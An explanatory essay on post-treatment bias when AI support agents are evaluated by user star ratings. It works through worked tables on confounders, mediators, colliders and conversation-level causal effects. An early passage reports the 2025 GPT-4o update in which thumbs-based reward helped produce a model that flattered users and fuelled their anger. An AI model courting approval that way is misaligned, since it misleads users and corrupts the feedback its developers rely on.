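# Post-treatment bias: controlling for variables that an AI agent itself influences

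## Why user ratings are adjusted, and what adjustment assumes

Post-treatment bias is the error that results when an analyst estimates an action's effect on an outcome and, to make the comparison fair, controls for a variable that the action itself could change. The estimate then differs from the effect the analyst set out to measure, and sometimes has the opposite sign. Epidemiologists, sociologists and economists have all encountered it. Anyone who judges an AI agent by its users' ratings runs the same risk, because the agent influences much of what an interaction log records, such as how long a conversation lasted or how the user felt by the end.

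Suppose a broadband company offers customer support through an AI agent in a chat window, and is running a new version of the agent alongside the old one. After each conversation the customer may give one to five stars, and the company wants to know how much the new version raises the rating. The *treatment*, the choice whose effect the company wants to estimate, is the version a customer gets. Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that other choices could be the treatment, such as the agent's opening message or one later reply.

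The answer may affect more than which version stays in service, because developers also use user ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case fairly candidly. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it despite some expert testers' misgivings, then began to withdraw it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift.

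In that story the replies presumably did earn their thumbs-up, but users had rewarded the wrong quality. A rating can also depend very little on the reply it is attached to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers improving chat models in production trained models to predict users' thumbs. They found that the predictions depended more on the mood of earlier turns than on the quality of the latest reply. The balance of thumbs up and down also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the kind of request. The developers judged the predictions unfit for direct optimisation and kept them as one extra score for ranking candidate replies.

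### What a raw average mixes together

Suppose the old version averages 3.96 stars and the new one 3.54. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the new version is worse. Its customers may have arrived angrier or with harder problems, or the network may have gone down on the days when the new version handled most of the traffic.

There is good evidence that users' mood on arrival affects their ratings. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues had participants read a story about a broken camera and then seek help from a simulated customer-service chatbot. A random half read a version with extra details designed to make them angry, such as a shipping delay and a run of unhelpful phone calls. Everyone then went through the same scripted chat, which ended ambiguously, and rated five aspects of the service from one to five stars. With a plain, nameless bot, the angered participants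 gave 2.58 stars on average and the others gave 3.16. With a bot that had a face and the name Jamie, the averages were 2.09 and 3.44. Because the script was fixed, the bot's conduct cannot explain why angry people gave fewer stars. These were paid participants imagining a mishap, and real customers may react more or less strongly, but a gap of half a star to more than a full star would exceed most differences between two versions of an agent.

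The evidence that ratings depend on the kind of task is weaker. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) analysed about 5,000 rated conversations with a deployed assistant that talked people through cooking and home repairs. The mean rating was 3.44 overall, 4.01 for recipes and 3.72 for do-it-yourself jobs. The researchers attributed the difference between recipes and do-it-yourself jobs to better-curated recipe content. Nobody assigned people to cook or to repair, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, a version that received mostly repair jobs would start at a disadvantage of more than a quarter of a star.

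Ferreira and colleagues also had three annotators rate 100 of the transcripts from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own star ratings. The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators applying stricter standards. It may also partly reflect what users brought to the conversation but never typed or said.

### The effect the company wants

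To say what a fair comparison would be, statisticians use *potential outcomes*, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to data without randomisation. For each customer i, let Yᵢ(new) be the stars that the customer would give after a conversation with the new version, and Yᵢ(old) the stars after one with the old version. The difference Yᵢ(new) − Yᵢ(old) is the effect on that customer. Its average over all customers is the *total effect*:

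total effect = E[Y(new) − Y(old)]

Here E stands for the average. The effect is "total" because it includes every path by which the version can change the rating. For example, the new version might earn higher ratings by explaining things better or by saving the customer time.

The company never observes both numbers for the same customer. If it lets a coin decide who gets which version, the two groups will be alike on average before the first message, and the plain difference between their mean ratings estimates the total effect. Without the coin, the difference contains a second term:

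E[Y | got new] − E[Y | got old] = E[Y(new) − Y(old) | got new] + (E[Y(old) | got new] − E[Y(old) | got old])

The first term on the right is the effect on the customers who got the new version. The bracketed term is the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if everyone had talked to the old version. Adjustment is meant to remove the bracketed term and leave only the effect.

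### A correction that works

Say the company's software reads each customer's opening message, labels the task easy or hard before either version has replied, and sends most of the hard tasks to the new version. Within each difficulty level, the software assigns customers at random. Each version handles 1,000 conversations.

| Task, as labelled at the start | Old version | New version | Difference |
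|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.2 stars (800 conversations) | 4.5 stars (200) | +0.3 |
| Hard | 3.0 stars (200) | 3.3 stars (800) | +0.3 |
| All | 3.96 stars | 3.54 stars | −0.42 |

The new version earns 0.3 stars more than the old one on both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall average is 0.42 stars lower. If its customers had all talked to the old version, their average rating would have been 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.24 stars, which is 0.72 below the 3.96 average from the old version's own customers. This gap is the bracketed term in the equation above, and 0.3 − 0.72 gives the misleading −0.42.

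The remedy is to compare tasks of equal difficulty. *Conditioning* on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, whether by regression, stratification, matching or dropping cases. Half of all the tasks were hard, so the analyst gives each row of the table equal weight and gets an average of 3.9 stars for the new version and 3.6 for the old. The difference of +0.3 is the true effect. A regression of stars on version and difficulty gives the same figure here because the new version helps equally with both kinds of task. If it helped more with one kind, the regression could weight the two gains differently from the company's actual mix of tasks, so averaging by hand would be safer.

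Task difficulty is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the rating. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, sort such cases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow stands for a possible direct effect of one variable on another:

version ← task difficulty → rating

A third arrow runs from version to rating and represents the effect the company wants to measure. Task difficulty also creates an association between version and rating that is unrelated to the agent's quality, and conditioning on difficulty removes that association.

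### Two positions in which conditioning does harm

Other *covariates*, the recorded variables that an analysis might adjust for, sit elsewhere in the diagram. A *mediator* is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the rating. If the new version settles matters in fewer messages and customers like short conversations, the length of the conversation is one:

version → conversation length → rating

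This path is part of the total effect. Comparing only conversations of equal length blocks it, so the estimate leaves out any gain in ratings that came from the new version being brief.

A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes, which become associated when an analyst holds the variable fixed. In the support chat, a transfer to a human colleague can have two causes:

version → transfer to a human ← network outage

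Suppose a coin assigns the versions and outages hit 200 of each version's 1,000 conversations. Both versions transfer every customer with an outage. Of the remaining 800, the old version transfers half and the new one only a tenth. The old version then has 600 transferred conversations, a third of them about outages; the new version has 280, of which 71% are. Across all conversations, version and outage are unrelated. Among the transferred ones they go together strongly, and since customers with a dead connection give few stars, the new version will look bad in that group for no fault of its own. (A transfer can also please or annoy the customer directly, which makes it a mediator as well. One variable can occupy both positions.)

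A well-known case in epidemiology may have the same structure. Infants of mothers who smoke die more often than other infants, but among infants of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Smoking is unlikely to protect small babies. Cinelli and colleagues give a plausible explanation: a small baby whose mother does not smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition, which may be deadlier than smoking.

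### The assumption behind the correction

Adjusting for task difficulty worked because the software set the difficulty label before either version said anything. Each customer's label D would therefore have been the same with either version, written in potential-outcomes notation as Dᵢ(new) = Dᵢ(old). A covariate that would have had the same value whatever the agent did is *exogenous*, while a variable that the treatment can change is a *post-treatment variable*.

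The correction also required that chance alone determine the version within each level of difficulty. If the company had also steered angry customers to the old version, adjusting for difficulty would not have been enough. The usual formal rule, the back-door criterion, requires that the covariates include no consequence of the treatment and that they block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Analysts tend to worry about the second requirement because a missing confounder is the familiar danger. The first is easy to violate without noticing, because you can't tell from a variable's name whether it is exogenous.

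Suppose the company loses its original difficulty labels and uses a classifier to grade difficulty from the finished transcripts. The customers, conversations and stars are the same as in the first table. The new version handled 400 of its 800 hard tasks so smoothly that they look easy in the transcripts. Those customers gave 3.9 stars on average, while customers with the other 400 hard tasks gave 2.7. The old version never made a hard task look easy.

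| Task, as graded from the transcript | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.2 stars (800 conversations) | 4.1 stars (600) | −0.1 |
| Hard | 3.0 stars (200) | 2.7 stars (400) | −0.3 |

Now the new version scores lower in both rows. Its "easy" row includes 400 hard tasks that it handled well, and these pull the average down from 4.5. Its "hard" row contains only the cases that went badly. Weighted by the overall shares of easy and hard, the adjusted difference is −0.16, although the total effect is still +0.3. The gap of 0.46, which more data would not shrink, is *post-treatment bias*: the difference between the intended effect and the estimate produced by conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

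Analysts can easily make this mistake with conversation length, the user's mood during the chat, follow-up behaviour and task outcome, because each predicts ratings and looks like a condition the agent worked under. Some developers already treat several of these variables as results of the agent's replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on the heart emojis that users attach to replies, and it lists other signals that could be used instead: whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns to the chatbot the following day. If these signals can measure how good a reply was, an analyst can hardly also treat them as conditions that the reply could not affect.

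### Where the warning comes from

In statistics the warning goes back at least to Paul Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984). Rosenbaum concluded that in observational studies, analyses with and without the post-treatment variable can both be biased, and that adjustment may be advisable when, for example, the variable stands in for an important earlier one that nobody recorded. Economists call the problem "bad control", the term used in Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009). They define bad controls as "variables that are themselves outcome variables in the notional experiment at hand". In *Can I get an indulgence for bad control?*, a post on the book's website, Angrist answered a reader who wanted to estimate how fuel prices affect the distance people drive while controlling for the efficiency of their cars.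 He replied that higher fuel prices lead some people to buy more efficient cars, and that a government planning a fuel tax does not need to know what drivers would do if they could not buy such cars.

Cinelli and colleagues say the textbook rule of controlling only for pre-treatment variables is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding bias. Some post-treatment variables are harmless to control for, and a few pre-treatment variables increase bias. The effect of controlling for a variable depends on how it is causally related to the treatment and the outcome, which an analyst has to know from outside the data.

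## Which choice of the agent is being judged

A variable is post-treatment only in relation to a particular treatment. The same entry in an interaction log can come after the choice of agent version but before the choice of a particular reply. Nobody can tell whether adjusting for that entry is a correction or a mistake until the analyst specifies which choice is being judged.

### Frustration at turn 3

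In the broadband company example, the customer writes turns 1 and 3 and the agent writes turns 2 and 4. Each version of the agent gets 1,000 customers, assigned by coin flip. The old version's reply at turn 2 tends to miss the point. By turn 3, 600 of its customers are frustrated, compared with 200 of the new version's. From turn 4 on, the two versions behave alike. Both open turn 4 with an apology for three-quarters of the frustrated customers and a quarter of the calm ones, chosen at random within each group, and otherwise go straight to the next repair step. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the star rating depends only on the customer's frustration and the reply at turn 4.

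The company first asks whether the apology helps.

| Customer at turn 3 | Plain reply at turn 4 | Apology at turn 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 2.4 stars (200 conversations) | 2.8 stars (600) | +0.4 |
| Calm | 4.0 stars (900) | 4.4 stars (300) | +0.4 |
| All | 3.71 stars | 3.33 stars | −0.38 |

Apologies appear to lower ratings by 0.38 stars, because the agent gives most of them to people who are already unhappy. Within each row, an apology adds 0.4 stars, which is its true effect. The frustration came before the reply at turn 4 and is a confounder here, so the analyst has to adjust for it.

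Next the company sorts the same 2,000 conversations by version.

| Customer at turn 3 | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 2.7 stars (600 conversations) | 2.7 stars (200) | 0 |
| Calm | 4.1 stars (400) | 4.1 stars (800) | 0 |
| All | 3.26 stars | 3.82 stars | +0.56 |

This time the rows mislead and the bottom line is right. The new version raises ratings by 0.56 stars, and it does so by frustrating fewer people at turn 2. An analyst who compares only equally frustrated customers finds no difference at all, because frustration is a mediator between version and rating:

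version → frustration at turn 3 → reply at turn 4 → rating

Frustration also directly affects the star rating. A regression of the rating on version, apology and frustration would correctly estimate the effect of the apology but not that of the version. Dropping frustration would bias the estimate for the apology.

The political scientist Matthew Blackwell describes the same problem in election campaigns in *Estimating dynamic treatment regimes*. Candidates adjust the tone of their advertising in response to the polls, so the polls confound the effect of the next advertisement, but earlier advertisements also influenced the polls. In *A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (2013), he argues that treating these decisions as if the candidate had made them all at once forces a choice between omitted-variable bias and post-treatment bias, and that methods built for sequences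 of decisions can avoid this choice.

Judging versions and judging replies can rank two agents in opposite orders. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which 100 users of each of two models begin by asking for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft nine times in ten, but the better model's drafts are mostly excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to attempt something harder. In the second round, the better model therefore receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model succeeds at 70% of difficult requests and the weaker at 30%, and they tie on routine ones. Over both rounds, the better model still has the lower success rate, about 81% against 87%.

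Choosing between the models at random in that experiment would correctly estimate the total effect on the success rate, which is negative. Comparing second-round requests of equal difficulty would instead show which model does better with the same request. Li calls the first quantity an induced-distribution effect and the second a common-distribution effect. Data from more users would not make the two effects equal, so the company has to decide which one it wants to know.

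### Six things to ask about a conversation

Fresh and Shin offer a fuller list of possible treatments. They write for political scientists who run experiments with chatbots, but the outcome Y can also be a star rating. Random assignment *identifies* an effect if data from enough randomised users would determine it without further assumptions about how people converse. The last column of the table shows whether random assignment before the conversation identifies the effect of each treatment.

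| Effect | Formula | What differs between the two cases | Does the coin toss identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | The condition z in which the user starts, with everything it includes | Yes |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | The rule π by which the agent turns a history into a reply | Yes, if the coin picks the policy and the policy then stays fixed |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | The agent's first message a₀ | Yes, if the coin picks the message and the agent speaks first |
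| Message given its history | E[Y(Hₜ, aₜ) − Y(Hₜ, aₜ′)] | One reply aₜ at turn t, after the same history Hₜ | No |
| Conversational feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | A property d of the exchange, such as its civility | No |
| Whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | The entire exchange c, word for word | No |

The *history* Hₜ is everything either side said before turn t. A *policy* includes whatever shapes the agent's replies to a history: its standing instructions, its training, and the settings that control how random its wording is. Because of that randomness, one policy can lead the same customer into quite different conversations, and the policy effect averages over them. For the broadband company, the agent's version is essentially a policy, so the total effect defined earlier is a policy effect. That effect loses its clear meaning if engineers update the new version halfway through the trial,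 or if the agent learns from one customer what to say to the next, because the experiment then no longer compares two fixed policies.

In customer support, the customer usually speaks first. Fresh and Shin note that the agent's opening message is then already a reply, so its effect is the effect of a message given the conversation before it.

Fresh and Shin imagine a study of whether civil conversation changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions. A coin flip assigns each participant to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. Two of those who get the uncivil bot are a 40-year-old therapist, who soon steers the exchange back to courtesy, and a 22-year-old internet troll, who replies with an insult and starts a quarrel. Because assignment was random, a researcher can still estimate the effect of being assigned to the uncivil bot without bias. But if the researcher scores the transcripts for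 civility and compares the polite ones with the rude ones, the comparison is partly between therapists and trolls, who may well have viewed democracy differently before the chat began.

The broadband company would make the same mistake if it scored its transcripts for warmth and credited the agent with the higher star ratings that warm conversations receive. Some of those conversations were warm because the customer was. Adding up warmth over all turns, which Fresh and Shin call a "dosage", does not help, because the customer contributes to every turn.

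### Judging a single reply

Most people who ask whether a reply was good are probably asking about the effect of that one message, given its history. Estimating this effect from an ordinary log requires three assumptions.

*Sequential ignorability* requires that, once the analyst knows the history, the reply the agent happened to send carries no further information about how this user would rate the conversation after any given reply. In symbols, with ⊥ for "is independent of" and the bar for "given":

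Aₜ ⊥ Y(Hₜ, aₜ) | Hₜ

*Consistency* requires that "the agent sent reply a" describe one definite intervention, so that the observed rating equals the potential rating under that reply. *Positivity* requires that each reply being compared have some chance of following each history. If the agent always apologises to furious customers, we cannot learn from any log how they would have rated a plain reply.

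Fresh and Shin doubt that real conversations meet these conditions. Their first proposition concerns ignorability. A user's character shapes what the user writes, which shapes the history, which shapes the agent's next reply, and the same character also affects the outcome. Users who receive different replies may therefore be different kinds of people. Among conversations that an analyst treats as having the same history, the gap between the observed difference and the true effect is

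bias = (E[Y(a) | agent sent a] − E[Y(a)]) − (E[Y(a′) | agent sent a′] − E[Y(a′)])

Each bracket measures how much the rating given after a reply would differ between the users who got that reply and all users with that history.

For AI agents, the objection is weaker than Fresh and Shin suggest. A human canvasser can react to a raised eyebrow that no transcript records. A text-only agent with fixed instructions has no information about the customer beyond its context. If the analyst has that full context too, any remaining variation in the agent's replies is random, and sequential ignorability holds. It fails if the agent has information the analyst lacks, such as the customer's account record. It can also fail if the log pools two versions of the agent that differ in both how often they apologize and how they reply later, because the version is then a confounder for the reply at turn 4.

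Positivity is harder to satisfy because hardly any two customers produce the same transcript. An analyst who compares only identical histories therefore has almost nothing to compare. Analysts usually replace the transcript with a summary, such as "frustrated at turn 3", but the summary may leave out something that influenced the agent.

Suppose the agent no longer apologises at random among the 800 frustrated customers. Half of them are annoyed and would give 3.0 stars after a plain reply and 3.4 after an apology. The other half are furious and would give 1.8 and 2.2. The agent responds to their wording and apologises to 250 of the annoyed and 350 of the furious, but the analyst's file labels them all only as "frustrated". Customers then average 2.7 stars whether they got an apology or a plain reply. The apology still adds 0.4 stars for every customer, but the analyst finds no effect. The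 formula gives a bias of (2.7 − 2.8) − (2.7 − 2.4) = −0.4. A finer label would remove the bias here, but each refinement leaves fewer conversations to compare under each label.

A small pilot of a health-coaching agent suggests how much the circumstances of a reply can affect its rating. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) collected seven students' one-to-five-star ratings of 280 individual replies. Replies for which the coach had used a tool, such as a web search, averaged 4.02 stars, and the others 4.38, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also reweighted the log, using a summary of the dialogue and the user to estimate how likely the coach was to use a tool at each turn. Estimated satisfaction under a rule of always using a tool was then only 0.03 standard deviations below that under a rule of never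 using one. The coach may have used tools at harder moments, but seven users are too few to establish that, and the reweighting also corrected for unrated replies, which may explain part of the change. Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and do not claim that their method gives an unbiased estimate for a rule applied over a long conversation.

Consistency is harder to check because it concerns what a message means. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells someone it understands their concern about democratic institutions. The reply sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a string of dismissive answers. If an analyst's summary puts both exchanges under one heading, the same reply amounts to two different treatments. The label "apology" may likewise cover both a curt "sorry" and a full account of what went wrong.

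The second proposition is about *bundled features*. A message has many properties, and they tend to vary together. Suppose that 80% of the agent's apologetic replies also offer the customer a credit on the next bill, compared with 20% of its plain replies. If the offer adds 0.5 stars and the apology itself adds 0.1, apologetic replies will average 0.1 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4 stars more than plain ones. This is a correct estimate of the effect of sending this kind of reply, but it is four times the effect of the apology itself. Randomising whole replies does not separate the two effects, because apologetic replies would still include the credit more often. The company would have to vary the apology and the credit independently.

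Randomising replies deals with the first proposition. If a coin picks the reply at turn 4, neither the customer's character nor anything missing from the log can influence the choice. Researchers already test mobile app prompts this way, in micro-randomised trials that randomise each participant repeatedly over time. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) notes that known randomisation probabilities guarantee both positivity and sequential ignorability. The same holds in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), which deals with a single outcome measured at the end, as a star rating usually is. If the odds are the same for everyone, the company can learn the average effect of an apology at turn 4 without matching histories. The result applies only to the turns at which replies were randomised.

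If turn 4 is the treatment, everything from turn 5 onwards is also a possible consequence of it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes experiments that alter one of the assistant's replies in a finished conversation and then replay the recorded user messages. The researchers state that the effects they measure exclude any that occur through changes in the user's later messages. Fresh and Shin's definition of a message effect includes those effects. If an apology at turn 4 leads the customer to explain the fault properly at turn 5, the improvement is part of the apology's effect under their definition, but a replay would miss it.

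### The user's first message

The first message seems to be the only part of a conversation that the agent cannot have influenced. In Li's model, the first prompt depends only on the user, while every later prompt also depends on the agent's replies. The difficulty label that corrected the company's first comparison relied on the first message being unaffected by the agent. That assumption would be doubtful if the two versions greeted customers differently before the customers typed anything.

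Adjusting for a customer's first message is riskier when customers return. Suppose each customer is randomly assigned to one version of the agent for a month. The version doesn't affect the first message of the first chat, but it may affect the first message of the third, because two earlier chats with the new version may have taught the customer what to ask and how to phrase it. If the new version teaches people to describe a fault precisely, their later problems will look easier, and adjusting for that apparent ease will remove part of the version's effect.

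Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users of a public chatbot. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions, although they kept bringing new tasks. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, roughly as much as a newcomer's. This is consistent with a change of model altering first messages. But these users chose to switch, perhaps because they had new things to try, and Zhu and colleagues say their data cannot settle causal claims.

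Other evidence suggests that people learn rather little. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Over a user's time with the service, message complexity rose by 6–10% and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The users as a group changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier arrivals. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the public chatbot's logs contain unusually many heavy users, so the logs are a poor guide to ordinary customers. Users could still have changed in opposite directions, which would keep the average changes small, and neither study randomly assigned people to different agents. First messages probably drift only modestly during a trial of a few weeks. The company can avoid the question by adjusting only for messages that customers sent before the coin toss.

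Habits that users formed before the coin toss do not bias the comparison, but they affect what the company measures. Li points out that users may have stopped asking for things the old model did badly. If the new model is better at exactly those things, the trial will show no gain until users start asking for them again.

Memory features carry the agent's influence into the next session even if the customer has learned nothing. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the assistant extracts statements about the user from each turn or finished session, stores them, and places them in its context with the user's next opening question. Two customers can type identical first messages while their agents start from different notes, and an ordinary transcript will not show the difference. As with frustration at turn 3, how to treat the notes depends on what is being judged.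 An analyst judging one reply should count them as part of the history, because the agent had them in its context when it wrote, but an analyst judging a month with the new version should not adjust for them, because that version helped produce them.

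## Conversation length: adjusting for a mediator

Analysts may adjust for conversation length as a proxy for difficulty, because hard problems take longer to solve and leave customers less satisfied, and length is in every log. But an agent that explains things badly also makes conversations longer. When versions of the agent are assigned at random, any difference in length between them beyond chance is caused by the agent. Length is then a mediator, and short algebra shows exactly how much adjusting for it changes the estimate.

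### How much the adjustment removes

Suppose the broadband company randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each version. The old version asks its diagnostic questions one at a time, while the new one asks them together, which shortens conversations by four turns on average. The new version also explains repairs more clearly, which raises ratings by 0.2 stars regardless of conversation length. With either version, each extra turn lowers the rating by 0.1 stars.

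| Turns in the conversation | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 stars (100 conversations) | 4.2 stars (600) | +0.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 stars (300) | 3.8 stars (300) | +0.2 |
| 14 | 3.2 stars (600) | 3.4 stars (100) | +0.2 |
| All | 3.4 stars (average 12 turns) | 4.0 stars (average 8 turns) | +0.6 |

The new version raises ratings by 0.6 stars. An analyst who compares only conversations of equal length finds a difference of 0.2 stars in every row, and so reports a third of the effect. The other 0.4 stars come from the new version shortening many conversations from 14 turns to 6.

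A regression gives the same answer. The analyst fits the equation

rating = a + b × new + c × length + error

where "new" is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old. The coefficient b is the length-adjusted difference between the versions, and c is the slope of the rating on length. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit such an equation, makes the errors average zero within each version. The two mean ratings are therefore

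mean rating (new) = a + b + c × mean length (new)

mean rating (old) = a + c × mean length (old)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference in mean rating = b + c × difference in mean length

With a coin toss, the difference in mean rating estimates the total effect, and the difference in mean length estimates the version's effect on length. So

total effect = adjusted coefficient + (slope of the rating on the mediator × effect of the treatment on the mediator)

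For the broadband company this is 0.2 + (−0.1 × −4) = 0.6. Adjusting for length removes the whole of the second term.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any data set we fit these equations to. Because a coin toss assigned the versions, we can interpret the differences in rating and length as effects of the version. The coin toss doesn't justify a causal interpretation of b and c, because nobody assigned the lengths. c is the effect of an extra turn, and b is the *direct effect* (the part of the version's effect that remains when length is held fixed), only if nothing else affects both length and rating. We know this condition holds in the example because we made up the numbers.

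The same formula covers cases in which adjustment does more damage. In each row of the next table, a turn still costs 0.1 stars.

| What the new version does | Effect through length | Length-adjusted estimate | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves four turns and explains more clearly | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Saves four turns and is otherwise identical | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Saves four turns but sounds curt | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
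| Adds four turns but sounds friendlier | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the second row, the whole effect runs through conversation length, so the adjusted estimate is zero. The engineers made the agent briefer, as they intended, and customers liked it, but the analyst would tell them that nothing had improved. In the last two rows, the adjusted estimate has the wrong sign. A company that relied on it would reject the curt version, which customers prefer to the old one, and launch the friendly version, which wastes customers' time.

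### A simulation with a known answer

Simulations can check the formula because the person who writes them sets the true effect. In *The consequences of controlling for a post-treatment variable*, Vanhove (2021) imagines a teaching method meant to improve conversational French. The researcher controls for vocabulary but tests it after the lessons, when the method may already have improved it. In one simulation, the method directly adds 1 point to conversational skill. It also adds 1.5 points to vocabulary, and each point of vocabulary adds half a point to conversational skill. The total effect is 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.75.

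Vanhove generated 5,000 data sets, each with 100 learners per group, and analysed every one with and without the vocabulary score. The estimates averaged 1.75 without it and 1.00 with it. Both numbers are correct, but they estimate different effects. The first is the effect of the method on conversational skill. The second is the effect that would remain if the method taught no vocabulary, which is an odd way to evaluate a language course, though a researcher studying how the method works might want to know it.

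People also adjust for covariates to make an estimate more precise, but adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects often doesn't do this. In this simulation, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.16 without the vocabulary score and 0.18 with it. In another simulation, where the method improved vocabulary but vocabulary had no influence on conversation, adjustment caused no bias but still raised the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.18. The treatment and the covariate are correlated, so the regression has less independent variation from which to estimate the treatment's effect. An analyst who adds conversation length "just in case" may therefore lose precision even if length has no effect on ratings.

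### Minutes of use in a four-week trial

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI raised the same issue with real users. Its outcomes were questionnaire scores on loneliness and related matters, and the mediator was time spent with the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) gives the full account. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) summarises the trial alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

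The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. They asked each participant to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and randomly assigned each one to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. Some participants could only type, some had a voice mode instructed to be formal and efficient, and the rest had a voice mode instructed to be lively and to reflect the user's emotions. The daily conversation was open-ended, on a set personal topic such as a treasured memory, or on a set impersonal topic such as budgeting. Everyone could keep talking after the daily task.

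People talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. It was 6.02 minutes for open-ended conversations, 5.12 for personal ones and 4.92 for impersonal ones. Because participants were randomly assigned to conditions, the conditions are the obvious explanation for these differences. Minutes of use are therefore a post-treatment variable in this trial, as turns are for the broadband company.

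In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues nevertheless controlled for average daily minutes in their main models of week-four scores, along with each participant's starting score, age and gender. The table gives the models' estimates for the two voice modes compared with text, and for the slope on minutes.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | Slope on daily minutes, per standard deviation |
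|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | +0.040 |

On these figures, people with a voice mode ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences are small. For loneliness, 0.04 points is about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start of the month (0.77 points).

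The identity shows the direction in which the control moved these estimates. Voice increased the minutes, and more minutes went with more loneliness and more dependence, so the second term is positive for both outcomes. The total effect of voice must then be less favourable than the adjusted figures. (With other covariates in the model, the identity requires a difference in minutes adjusted for the same covariates, but random assignment makes that close to the plain difference.)

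It is harder to work out how much less favourable, because the slopes are per standard deviation of daily use and can't be multiplied directly by the gap of one or two minutes. We can still calculate how large a shift in use would have cancelled the whole benefit. For loneliness, the voice modes would have had to raise daily use by 1.2 standard deviations (neutral) or 1.0 (engaging). For dependence, the figures are 0.7 and 1.1.

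### Why the significant effects disappeared

The paper's conclusion later changed. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports in its abstract that no significant effects of the experimental conditions were detected. The October 2025 models of week-four scores control for starting score, age and gender, but no longer for minutes.

The March figures suggest that dropping the bad control is at best part of the reason the finding vanished. In the March version, Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of personal rather than open-ended conversations on dependence at −0.058, with a standard error of 0.020. That is 2.9 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of about two. Personal conversations were shorter than open-ended ones, and shorter use went with less dependence, so by the identity, removing the control should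 push this estimate further from zero. Yet in the later version the researchers detected no significant effect of any condition.

The number of rows per participant in the March models may matter more. The regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which fits 4,905 rows of data, or five per participant. Software that treats five rows from one person as five people understates the standard errors by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. A correction of that size would raise the standard error from 0.020 to about 0.045, leaving the estimate of −0.058 only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

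If the other standard errors in the March table need the same correction, the neutral voice's effect on loneliness was also only 1.3 standard errors from zero, even with minutes in the model. The March version also had a second model that allowed for repeated measurements of the same person and still controlled for minutes. In it, each voice mode's effect on loneliness was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.02. The evidence that voice reduced loneliness was weak from the start, whether or not one controls for minutes.

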